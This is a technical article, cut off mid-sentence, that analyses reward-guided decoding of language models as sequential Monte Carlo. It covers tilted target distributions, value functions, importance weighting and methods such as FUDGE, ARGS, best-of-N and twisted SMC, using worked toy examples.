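# Limits of reward-guided decoding, analysed with sequential Monte Carlo theory

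## What is reward-guided decoding trying to sample?

Reward-guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model as it generates text, without changing the model's weights. A separate scoring function rates complete or partial outputs, and the decoding program favours those that score well. People typically use these methods to get more correct answers on mathematics and coding problems, or to keep text in a required format or free of offensive language. Fine-tuning pursues the same goals by changing the weights. Most reward-guided methods amount to exact or approximate versions of sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), a family of algorithms that approximates a difficult probability distribution with a population of weighted candidates. Statisticians have studied SMC since the 1990s, and their results establish limits on how well steering can work for a given amount of computation.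 Those limits only make sense relative to a target, the distribution that a perfect steering method would sample from.

### Generating text from a frozen model

A language model generates text step by step. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The decoding program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Write $y_{1:H} = (y_1, \dots, y_H)$ for an output of $H$ steps, where a step is a single token or a block of tokens, and write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the base model, the frozen model whose outputs the method steers. The probability of a whole output is the product of the step probabilities:

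$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:H}) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1}).$$

The prompt is fixed, so the formulas omit it. Real outputs vary in length, but most of the theory fixes the length $H$ for simplicity.

A reward $r(y)$ is a number assigned to a complete output $y$. It may come from a model trained on human preferences, a classifier that detects bad behaviour, or a verifier that checks whether an answer is right. These rewards usually depend on the whole text. For example, one false line makes a proof invalid, however fluent each line is. But common decoding settings, such as temperature, which makes the next-token probabilities more or less peaked, act on one token at a time. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives this mismatch as the reason for including the reward in the sampling distribution itself.

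### The tilted target

The usual way to do that is to multiply each output's base-model probability by a non-negative factor $\tau(y)$ that depends on its reward, and then to rescale so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\tau(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\tau(y).$$

This $\pi^*$ is the tilted target. The normalising constant $Z$ is the average of the reward factor over base-model outputs. An output that has probability zero under the base model also has probability zero under $\pi^*$, whatever its reward, so steering only redistributes probability among outputs the base model can already produce.

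Two choices of $\tau$ cover most of the literature. The first is $\tau(y) = \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, where $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly reward counts. It comes out of a problem that fine-tuning researchers had already posed: find the distribution $\pi$ that earns a high average reward without straying far from the base model. They measure the straying with the KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and positive otherwise. The quantity to maximise is

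$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The solution takes two lines. Put both terms under one sum, then use the fact that $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ equals $Z\,\pi^*(y)$:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}} = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

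Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it vanishes exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. The tilted target is therefore the unique optimum, with score $\beta \log Z$. Any other sampler $\pi$ scores lower on the penalised objective by exactly $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, so the gap in score measures how far the sampler is from the target.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces the exponential form to work on information projection by Kullback and Khairat in 1966 and Csiszár in 1975.

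The second choice of $\tau$ is a yes/no constraint, with $\tau(y) = 1$ if the output satisfies it and $0$ if not. Then $\pi^*$ is the base model's distribution conditional on satisfying the constraint, and $Z$ is the probability that an unsteered output satisfies it. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Every string with a curse word gets probability zero, and all the others keep their probabilities relative to one another.

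### A small example: strings without a c

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyse a toy problem in which every relevant quantity has a closed form. Outputs are strings of length $H$ over the letters a, b and c. The base model is uniform, so it picks each letter with probability 1/3 regardless of what came before. The reward is 1 if the string contains no c, and 0 otherwise. With the yes/no tilt, $\pi^*$ is uniform over the $2^H$ strings made only of a and b, and

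$$Z = (2/3)^H.$$

At $H = 10$ there are 59,049 strings, of which 1,024 contain no c, so $Z \approx 0.017$. At $H = 100$, $Z \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-18}$. The constraint on each letter is the same at both lengths, but a longer string gives the base model more chances to break it.

The exponential tilt behaves differently on the same strings. With $H = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, a c-free string gets only $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of any other, and the target still puts about 95% of its probability on strings that contain a c. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, and 99.7% of the probability falls on c-free strings. At $H = 100$ with the same $\beta$, the share of c-free strings is about $5 \times 10^{-14}$, and raising it to one half would require $\beta$ near 0.025. A value of $\beta$ that works for short outputs can therefore leave long ones almost unsteered. A perfect sampler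 would not help, because the target itself gives c-free strings so little probability.

### The value function and exact step-by-step sampling

The definition of $\pi^*$ refers to complete outputs, but a language model writes one step at a time. To sample $\pi^*$ in order, the decoding program has to know how promising a partial output is. The exact measure of promise is the value function, the expected reward factor if the base model completes the text from here:

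$$V^*(y_{1:h}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\tau(y_{1:H}) \mid y_{1:h}\big].$$

For a complete output $V^*$ equals $\tau$, and for the empty output it equals $Z$. In between, the value at one step is the base model's average of the values at the next:

$$V^*(y_{1:h}) = \sum_{y_{h+1}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{h+1} \mid y_{1:h})\, V^*(y_{1:h+1}).$$

Now multiply the base model's next-step probabilities by $V^*$ and rescale. By the recursion, the rescaling factor is just the value of the text so far, so the steered step probabilities are

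$$\pi^*(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})\, \frac{V^*(y_{1:h})}{V^*(y_{1:h-1})}.$$

When these step probabilities are multiplied over all $H$ steps, each value in a numerator cancels with the same value in the next denominator. The only values left are the last numerator value, $\tau(y_{1:H})$, and the first denominator, $Z$, so the product is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\tau(y)/Z$, the tilted target. A single left-to-right pass with no discarded drafts therefore samples $\pi^*$ exactly.

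In the toy problem, $V^*$ after $h$ steps is $(2/3)^{H-h}$ if the text has no c and 0 if it has one. Each c-free step multiplies the value by 3/2, so the probabilities of a and b rise from 1/3 each under the base model to 1/2 each. The probability of c falls from 1/3 to 0 because adding a c makes the value 0.

Forbidding the letter c would be enough to sample correctly in this problem, but only because choosing a or b leaves the same chance of finishing with an acceptable string. It would no longer be enough if a string starting with a had to consist entirely of a's, while a string starting with b only had to avoid c. At $H = 10$, one acceptable string would start with a and 512 would start with b, so $\pi^*$ would start with a with probability 1/513. A program that only blocks illegal letters as they come up would write ten a's half the time. Every output would be legal, but the distribution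 would be badly wrong. A similar problem arises with temperature. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues point out that sharpening each next-token distribution separately does not in general give the same result as sharpening the distribution over whole sequences, because the token-by-token version rescales at every step by a factor that depends on the text so far.

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) use the SMC term "optimal twist function" for the value function $V^*$. The "lookahead term" of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues plays the same role. $V^*$ averages over what the base model would write from a partial output, whereas the value function of ordinary reinforcement learning would, for a task like this, be the best reward reachable from that output.

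### Why the value function is hard to get

Steering is hard only because $V^*$ is hard to compute. Computing it from the definition means summing over every possible completion, and the number of completions grows exponentially with the steps remaining. The three-letter alphabet at $H = 100$ gives about $5 \times 10^{47}$ strings, and a real model has many thousands of possible tokens at each step, not three. The toy problem avoids this sum only because its symmetry gives a formula for $V^*$.

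In practice people use an estimate $\hat V$. In one popular approach, the base model completes many partial outputs, and a second model is trained by least squares to predict each completion's final reward factor from the partial text. With unlimited data and a flexible enough predictor this converges to $V^*$, but Rohatgi and colleagues note that finite samples, imperfect optimisation and a predictor of the wrong form all leave errors. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, also describe methods that fit $\hat V$ to satisfy the one-step recursion, and others that train a classifier to tell partial outputs of $\pi^*$ from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, since the ratio of a partial output's probability under $\pi^*$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is proportional to $V^*$. A process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score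 partial solutions, often serves as $\hat V$, and Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, formalise PRMs as approximate value functions.

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues estimate the lookahead term without training, by sampling a few continuations of the current text during generation and averaging over them. The average is correct in expectation when the continuations run to the end, but it is useful only if success is not too rare. With ten letters left in a c-free string, about one completion in 58 succeeds, so a few hundred samples give a fair estimate. With a hundred letters left, a million completions would almost certainly all fail. The estimate would then be zero for a, b and c alike, and the program could not use it to choose the next letter.

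### Measuring the distance from the target

With only $\hat V$ to hand, a sampler produces some distribution other than $\pi^*$, and the theory needs a way to state how far off it is. Besides the KL divergence, two measures recur. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The chi-square divergence averages squared relative errors:

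$$D_{\text{TV}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y \lvert p(y) - q(y) \rvert, \qquad D_{\chi^2}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y \frac{(p(y) - q(y))^2}{q(y)}.$$

TV is the easiest to interpret. If a sampler is within 0.05 of $\pi^*$ in TV, its chance of giving a correct answer differs from the target's by at most five percentage points. The three measures satisfy $2 D_{\text{TV}}^2 \le D_{\text{KL}} \le D_{\chi^2}$, so a small chi-square divergence guarantees that the other two are small, but they can be small even when the chi-square divergence is large.

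In one step of the toy problem, the target is $p = (1/2, 1/2, 0)$ and the base model is $q = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. Extending this example to whole strings shows how differently the measures grow.

| Target compared with base model | One step | H = 10 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.33 | 0.98 | almost exactly 1 |
| KL divergence | 0.41 | 4.1 | 41 |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.5 | 57 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

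TV cannot exceed 1 and soon gets close to it, while KL adds up over steps and chi-square grows exponentially. The order of the arguments matters for KL and chi-square. Swapping the arguments makes both infinite here, because the base model gives positive probability to strings that have zero probability under the target.

Chi-square is also the most sensitive to rare outputs with large probability ratios. Suppose an output has probability 0.01 under $p$ and 0.0001 under $q$, and the only other output has the remaining probability. TV is then about 0.01 and KL about 0.04, but chi-square is 0.98. This sensitivity is useful for analysing SMC, because a rare output with a hundred times its expected weight can dominate the population of candidates.

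### Sampling or maximising

If the reward measures what people want, a method could search for the output with the highest reward instead of sampling from a distribution.

Korbak and colleagues object that plain reward maximisation has a degenerate solution, a model that puts all its probability on the single best sequence. This would happen even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration, so the problem is separate from flaws in the reward. As signs of this collapse in practice, they cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, story generation and code generation. The tilted target avoids the collapse because it includes the base model's distribution. They also argue that an explicit target makes bad results easier to diagnose, because one can check separately whether the target expresses what people want and whether the sampler reaches that target.

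They also consider the objection that, for a task such as translation, a user wants only the single best output. They answer that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is, and that the most probable output is often poor, so methods that draw many outputs and combine them do better. This is a fair argument against picking the most probable text, but it is weaker against picking the text with the highest reward, at least where the reward reliably measures correctness.

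Rohatgi and colleagues have a stronger argument for that case. They show that when the guide is an averaged value function, searching for the maximum can yield less reward than sampling. In their example the outputs are strings of $H$ bits and the base model is uniform. A string that starts with 1 earns a reward of $2^{1-H/2}$. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its whole second half is zeros, and 0 otherwise. For the first half of the string, the exact $V^*$ is twice as high after an initial 1 as after an initial 0, because so few of the strings starting with 0 earn the reward. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-valued partial outputs at each step, therefore discards every string starting with 0 unless it keeps more than $2^{H/2-1}$ partial outputs. At $H = 20$ that means more than 512, and with fewer it ends with a reward of about 0.002. Sampling from $\pi^*$ earns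 at least 1/3 on average. Beam search would succeed if the guide gave the highest reachable reward, but completions provide estimates of the average. Rohatgi and colleagues add that beam search does better on other problems, so neither approach is always better.

The sampling view takes the reward as given, but most rewards are proxies. If $r$ overrates some kind of bad answer, exact sampling from $\pi^*$ will produce more of it, and a smaller $\beta$ makes this worse. The tilted target uses $\beta$ to set how strongly to favour reward, but gives no rule for choosing it. Korbak and colleagues concede that their Bayesian account gives little guidance on such settings. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that how strongly to favour reward should depend on the reward model's accuracy and the spread of scores among the candidates, and it analyses the choice through regret, the shortfall from the best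 achievable result.

The sampling view also doesn't describe very well what happens when a user draws several answers and keeps one. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) observes that best-of-N, which draws $N$ complete outputs and returns the one with the highest reward, depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution and not on its mean. A sampler whose outputs are usually mediocre but occasionally excellent may match $\pi^*$ poorly and still serve that user better than one that matches it accurately.

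Some evidence suggests that the gap matters on real tasks. Golowich and colleagues found that the quantities in their theory predict the sampling error of SMC on a test problem built for the purpose. On mathematics benchmarks, though, accuracy was often higher when the PRM was further from the true value function, as measured by their chi-square estimate. They suggest that the theory may have to go beyond sampling to explain this.

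## How does sequential Monte Carlo work, and which decoding methods are versions of it?

A single left-to-right pass guided by an estimate $\hat V$ instead of the exact value function $V^*$ samples from the wrong distribution, and repeating the pass only yields more samples from that distribution. SMC corrects for the error by generating several partial outputs in parallel, weighting each one, and shifting computation towards those with higher weights as generation proceeds.

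### Weighting complete outputs

The correction is easiest to see when it happens only once, at the end. Draw $N$ complete outputs from a proposal $q$, which can be any distribution that gives positive probability to every output the target can produce. Give each output the importance weight

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\tau(y)}{q(y)},$$

and then pick one of the $N$ at random, with probability proportional to weight. Outputs that $q$ produces too often get low weights, and those it produces too rarely get high ones. This is importance sampling. The average weight is also an estimate of the normalising constant $Z$, since the average of $w$ under $q$ is $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\tau(y)$.

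This method's weakness is that it evaluates outputs only after they are finished. Even if most of them go wrong in the first line, the program still generates every line that follows.

### The algorithm

SMC applies the same correction after every step. For that it needs a target at each length, and it builds one from the value estimate:

$$\hat\pi_h(y_{1:h}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:h})\,\hat V(y_{1:h}), \qquad \hat V(y_{1:H}) = \tau(y_{1:H}).$$

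In the second equation, the true reward factor replaces the estimate $\hat V$ at the final step, so the last target is $\pi^*$ no matter how inaccurate $\hat V$ was for shorter texts.

The program starts with $N$ copies of the empty output, called particles, and goes through the first three steps below for $h = 1, \dots, H$:

1. **Extend.** Draw the next step $y_h$ of each particle from the proposal $q(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})$.
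2. **Reweight.** Multiply each particle's weight by the incremental weight
$$w_h = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})}{q(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})} \cdot \frac{\hat V(y_{1:h})}{\hat V(y_{1:h-1})}.$$
3. **Resample.** Before going on to the next step, draw $N$ particles with replacement, with probability proportional to weight, and make all weights equal again.
4. **Output.** After step $H$, draw one particle with probability proportional to its weight.

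The first fraction in $w_h$ corrects for drawing from the proposal, and equals 1 when the proposal is the base model. The second fraction is the factor by which the new step changed the estimated value. When the incremental weights along any one text are multiplied together, the intermediate $\hat V$ terms cancel, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The product is the importance weight of the complete output divided by the constant $\hat V(\varnothing)$, the value estimate for the empty output. The intermediate estimates therefore affect how the program allocates its computation, but not the final target.

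### Four particles on a short string

Take the strings over a, b and c from the previous section, with $H = 2$ and a reward factor of 1 for strings without a c. The target gives probability 1/4 to each of aa, ab, ba and bb, and $Z = 4/9$. Suppose the value estimate wrongly rates b at half the value of a: $\hat V(\varnothing) = 1$, $\hat V(\text{a}) = 1$, $\hat V(\text{b}) = 1/2$ and $\hat V(\text{c}) = 0$. The true value is 2/3 after a or b. One run with the base model as proposal might go like this:

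| | Particle 1 | Particle 2 | Particle 3 | Particle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | a | b | c | a |
| Weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance in each resampling draw | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Text after resampling | a | a | a | b |
| Text after the second letter | aa | ab | ac | ba |
| Weight | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Chance of being the output | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

The faulty estimate left only one particle starting with b. At the second step, the incremental weight divides by $\hat V(\text{b}) = 1/2$, which doubles that particle's weight and brings the chance of an output starting with b back to one half. Returning to exactly one half is a coincidence of this run, but the correction always works in the same direction.

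### The estimate of Z is unbiased, but the samples are not

With resampling after every step but the last, SMC estimates the normalising constant by multiplying the average incremental weights:

$$\hat Z = \hat V(\varnothing) \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_h^{(i)}.$$

In the run above this gives $0.625 \times 1 = 0.625$, compared with a true value of 0.444. The average over many runs is exactly $Z$, for any number of particles and any $\hat V$ that is zero only where $V^*$ is zero.

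The proof works backwards from the last step. A particle that enters this step with text $y_{1:H-1}$ receives an average incremental weight of $V^*(y_{1:H-1}) / \hat V(y_{1:H-1})$. Resampling chose the particles in proportion to their previous weights, which have $\hat V(y_{1:H-1})$ in the numerator, so the two copies cancel. This leaves an expression of the same form one step earlier, and repeating the argument back to the empty output gives $V^*(\varnothing)/\hat V(\varnothing) = Z/\hat V(\varnothing)$. In the example, a first letter of a contributes $1 \times 2/3$ on average and a first letter of b contributes $1/2 \times 4/3$, so the error in $\hat V$ cancels. Zhao and colleagues reach the same result by treating the whole run, with all its tokens and resampling choices, as a single importance-sampling draw.

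The output itself does not have this property. Suppose there are two outputs, A and B, equally likely under the base model, with reward factors 1 and 3. The target gives B probability 3/4. If the program draws two particles from the base model, both are A a quarter of the time, both are B a quarter of the time, and in the remaining half it picks B with probability 3/4. Overall it returns B with probability 0.625. One particle gives 0.5 and four give about 0.69, so the bias shrinks as $N$ grows but stays above zero for any finite $N$.

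The bias arises because every run returns exactly one output, whether its weights were high or low. A run with two B's has an average weight of 3 and a run with two A's has an average weight of 1, so the first should count three times as much. Counting each run in proportion to $\hat Z$ gives B a probability of exactly 3/4. Golowich and colleagues use this in an algorithm that accepts a run with probability proportional to its $\hat Z$, up to a cap, and otherwise starts again. They prove that its sampling error falls exponentially, whereas the error of plain SMC is guaranteed only to decline polynomially. The proof requires $\hat V$ to be within a constant factor of $V^*$ on every partial output.

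### Effective sample size and adaptive resampling

Resampling is random, so it adds noise, and it discards text that might have done well later. Most implementations therefore resample only when the weights have become uneven. They measure this by the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(w^{(1)} + \dots + w^{(N)}\big)^2}{\big(w^{(1)}\big)^2 + \dots + \big(w^{(N)}\big)^2},$$

where $w^{(i)}$ is the weight that particle $i$ has accumulated since the last resampling. The ESS is $N$ when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. After the first letter in the example it is $2.5^2 / 2.25 \approx 2.8$ out of 4. In adaptive resampling, the program resamples when the ESS drops below a chosen threshold and otherwise lets the weights accumulate. If it never resamples, SMC becomes importance sampling on complete outputs.

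A population of particles can have a high ESS and still be poor. The ESS measures only how evenly the weight is spread across the particles, and the weights depend on $\hat V$, which may be wrong. Suppose complete strings have ten letters and $\hat V$ equals 1 for every unfinished string. The weights of four particles would then stay equal for nine steps, with an ESS of 4. At the tenth step, all four weights would be zero about 93% of the time, because every string would contain a c.

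### Token-wise guidance is SMC with one particle

Many decoding methods generate a single text. At each step they multiply the base model's next-token probabilities by a score, rescale, and draw a token. In SMC terms this is one particle with the proposal $q \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\hat V$. The incremental weight then becomes

$$w_h = \frac{\sum_{v} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid y_{1:h-1})\,\hat V(y_{1:h-1}, v)}{\hat V(y_{1:h-1})},$$

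which is the same whichever token $v$ the program draws. With $\hat V = V^*$ it equals 1 at every step, and nothing needs correcting. With any other estimate it carries the correction, but a lone particle has no competitors, so the weight has no effect. In the two-letter example, token-wise guidance starts with a two thirds of the time, and no amount of repetition changes that. Zhu and Lu prove the general statement: one guided particle without a further correction cannot get arbitrarily close to the target unless the reward model is perfect.

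*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) fits this description closely. A classifier reads a partial text and predicts whether the finished text will have some attribute, such as formality, and the program multiplies the next-token probabilities by that prediction. For a yes/no reward, the ideal prediction is $V^*$. In one experiment, the program had to complete 154 Shakespeare couplets with a second line that kept the metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. It succeeded 44% of the time, against 0% for unsteered GPT-2. The method only approximates exact sampling, because the classifiers are imperfect, the program multiplies three of them together as if metre, rhyme and sentence ending were independent, and it considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

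Controlled decoding scores a partial text by its expected reward, $\mathbb{E}[r]$. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a network to predict this score and draw tokens in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r])$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The exponential tilt instead requires the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over completions. The exponential of an average is smaller than the average of the exponentials, and much smaller when success is rare.

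For the c-free strings with $H = 10$, the base model finishes without a c 2.6% of the time after a first letter a or b. With $\lambda = 1/\beta = 10$, controlled decoding multiplies the probabilities of a and b relative to c by about 1.3, while the tilted target multiplies them by about 574. Even with perfectly predicted expected rewards, controlled decoding would produce a c-free string only 28% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the tilted target and 1.7% for the base model. A larger $\lambda$ would raise the 28%, but controlled decoding still would not, in general, sample from the tilted target. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for an objective that balances reward against KL divergence one token at a time, and they note that this objective is more restrictive than the one for whole sequences.

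### Why a reward for finished texts may not work on unfinished ones

ARGS (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) scores partial responses with a reward model trained on complete ones, instead of using a value function. For each of the $k$ most likely next tokens, it computes the reward of the text so far plus that token, and adds $w$ times this reward to the base model's output for the token. It then picks the token with the highest total, or samples from the $k$ candidates with probabilities that increase with the total.

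Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, object that such a reward model may give unfinished texts any score. Training shows the model pairs of complete responses and adjusts it so that the preferred one scores higher. The loss depends only on the differences between these scores, so it does not constrain the scores of partial responses. In their extreme example, a model that scores every complete response correctly and every partial response as zero has the same loss as any other equally accurate model. With that reward model, ARGS would write like the base model until the last token.

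Their theorem describes what training doesn't guarantee, so real networks may still generalise sensibly to partial texts. Khanov and colleagues found that ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which suggests the scores for partial texts were somewhat informative. That figure is flattering because the same reward model both guided and evaluated the text, but GPT-4 also rated ARGS responses as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. Raising $w$ increased the average reward up to a point, then reduced it. The best setting also varies. Khanov and colleagues used $w = 1.5$ for their main model, while the ARGS baseline in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses 0.5 on four benchmarks and 1.0 on a fifth.

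Rashid and colleagues propose also training the reward model on partial responses, giving each the label of the full response it came from. With unlimited data, the difference between two partial scores then reflects how likely the first is to end in the preferred response. This method outperformed ARGS and controlled decoding in their tests. They show that each next-token distribution is a ratio of two distributions, tilted separately for texts of length $h$ and $h-1$, so the method still doesn't sample from a single tilted target. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, attribute this to the exact value function requiring an intractable sum over completions.

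The arbitrary partial scores that Rashid and colleagues describe would do less harm in SMC. As long as the scores are positive, they cancel out of the final weights, so they waste particles but don't change the distribution that SMC converges to as the number of particles grows.

### Methods that keep the best candidate

Best-of-N is the same as importance sampling with the base model as proposal, except that its last step picks the output with the highest reward instead of drawing one by weight. In the example with outputs A and B, it returns B unless all $N$ draws are A, so it returns B with probability $1 - 2^{-N}$, which tends to 1 rather than 3/4 as $N$ grows.

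At $N = 2$, best-of-N happens to return B with probability exactly 3/4. More generally, Mudgal and colleagues cite a result that best-of-N comes close to sampling from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. But while adding particles in SMC brings the sample closer to a fixed target, increasing $N$ in best-of-N gives the reward more weight, much like lowering $\beta$.

Mudgal and colleagues also use blockwise best-of-N, which draws several continuations of a fixed length from the base model, keeps the one with the highest estimated value, and repeats. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this is the same as best-of-N when the block is as long as the whole output. Shorter blocks are often more efficient. Mudgal and colleagues matched the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates, and in the 2025 paper four candidates per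 16-token block beat best-of-16 on worst-case reward.

However, drawing more candidates per block does not make blockwise selection converge to the tilted target. In the previous section's bit-string example, where beam search failed, blockwise selection with blocks no longer than half the string wrongly starts with 1 whenever any of its candidates does, so adding candidates makes this error more likely.

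Beam search resembles SMC more closely because it extends and prunes a population, but it prunes deterministically. In its original form, it searches for the most probable text. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) report that, for the prompt "The Fed says", a wide beam returned the single word "no" followed by the end of the text. LLaMA-7B generates this only about once in 125,000 attempts, but each longer continuation is even less likely because so many share the remaining probability. When a PRM supplies the scores, beam search looks for the highest-scoring text and treats those scores as exact.

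### Methods that weight and resample a population

Lew and colleagues use SMC to enforce constraints, such as a ban on words of more than five letters. If a decoder only blocks illegal tokens, the model can begin a long word and get stuck at "mortg", which it can't complete within the limit. Their program can use the same blocking as its proposal, but it also multiplies each particle's weight by the total probability the base model gives to the legal tokens. A particle stuck at "mortg" therefore loses weight, because the base model considers its legal continuations unlikely.

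In the earlier example, where a string starting with a must be all a's and one starting with b need only avoid c, these weights exactly correct the error from blocking alone. For each of the nine remaining letters, the incremental weight is 1/3 if the string starts with a and 2/3 if it starts with b, so the final weights are in the ratio 1 to 512, as the target requires. Lew and colleagues also change the resampling step. They give each particle several extensions, always keep the heaviest, and fill the remaining places by sampling from the rest according to weight, so the population doesn't fill up with copies.

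*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) uses no external reward. Its target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^\alpha$ with $\alpha > 1$, which favours outputs to which the base model already assigns high probability. In the notation used here, the reward factor is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha-1}$, and the intermediate score is the same power of the probability of the text so far. The proposal is the base model at temperature $1/\alpha$. On the MATH500 benchmark of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B answered 49.8% correctly at temperature 1 and 62.8% at the lower temperature. Adding weighting and resampling raised this to 71.5%.

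Markovic-Voronov and colleagues point out that the intermediate scores in both methods depend only on the text so far, so the intermediate targets do not match the true distribution of partial outputs. This mismatch affects how many particles the methods need, but not the distribution they approach. The twisted SMC of Zhao and colleagues follows the algorithm above with a learned $\hat V$ that accounts for possible continuations. Its proposal is either the base model or the base model multiplied by $\hat V$.

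Some particle filters converge to a different target. *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) defines its target as the base model's distribution conditional on a PRM accepting every step, which multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by the product of the step scores. The printed algorithm resamples in proportion to the exponential of the current score, without dividing by the exponential of the previous one. Its limit is therefore roughly $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ times the exponential of the sum of all the step scores.

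For example, suppose one solution scores 0.9 after each of four steps, and another scores 0.5 three times and then 0.9. Under the standard incremental weight, both end up with the same factor, because all but the last score cancel. The product of scores gives the first solution 5.8 times as much weight as the second, and the exponential of the sum gives it 3.3 times as much. The product makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. If the score instead estimates the chance of eventual success, as a value function does, both rules count evidence from early steps repeatedly. The target may still be useful. With 64 samples, the method raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on MATH500 to 59.6%, compared with 46.6% for best-of-N.

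### The methods side by side

In the table, unlimited compute means unlimited $N$ for the methods with a population. The three token-wise methods have no $N$ to increase, so the last column gives the distribution they sample from.

| Method | Particles | Proposal | Intermediate score | Selection rule | Limit with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-output importance sampling | N | Any, often the base model | None | Draw one by weight | π* |
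| Best-of-N | N | Base model | None | Highest final reward | The highest-reward output |
| FUDGE | 1 | Base model × predicted success, top 200 tokens | Predicted chance of the attribute | Draw each token | π* only with exact predictions and no cut-off |
| Controlled decoding, token-wise | 1 | Base model × exp(λ × expected reward) | Expected reward | Draw each token | Optimum of a per-token objective, if the expected reward is exact |
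| ARGS | 1 | Top k tokens of the base model | Full-response reward applied to partial text | Highest total, or a draw | No known sequence-level target |
| Blockwise best-of-N | N candidate blocks, one kept | Base model | Expected reward | Highest score in each block | The best-scoring block at every stage |
| Beam search | N | Likely continuations of each beam | Text probability or PRM score | N highest scores | The highest-scoring output |
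| SMC steering | N, with several extensions each | Base model, with or without blocking | Constraint intact so far | Resample, then draw by weight | π* |
| Twisted SMC | N | Base model, or base model × V̂ | Learned V̂ | Resample, then draw by weight | π* |
| PRM particle filtering | N | Base model at temperature 0.8 | Raw PRM score | Resample by exponentiated score | Roughly, base model × exp(sum of scores) |
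| Power-SMC | N | Base model at temperature 1/α | Probability of the text so far, to the power α − 1 | Resample at low ESS, then draw by weight | Proportional to the base-model probability to the power α |

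## How many complete samples are needed when only finished outputs are scored?

Best-of-N and importance sampling on complete outputs need no value estimate $\hat V$. How many draws from the base model they take depends on the ratio

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{\tau(y)}{Z},$$

which is how many times more often the target produces an output than the base model does. With the base model as proposal, $\rho(y)$ is also the importance weight of $y$, rescaled so that it averages 1 over base-model outputs.

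### Why the weights become uneven

The ratio for a complete output is a product of $H$ factors, one for each step:

$$\rho(y) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \rho_h, \qquad \rho_h = \frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})}.$$

Given the text so far, each factor averages 1 under the base model. Suppose it also has variance $v$, so that its square averages $1+v$. These averages multiply from step to step, even when the steps depend on one another, and therefore

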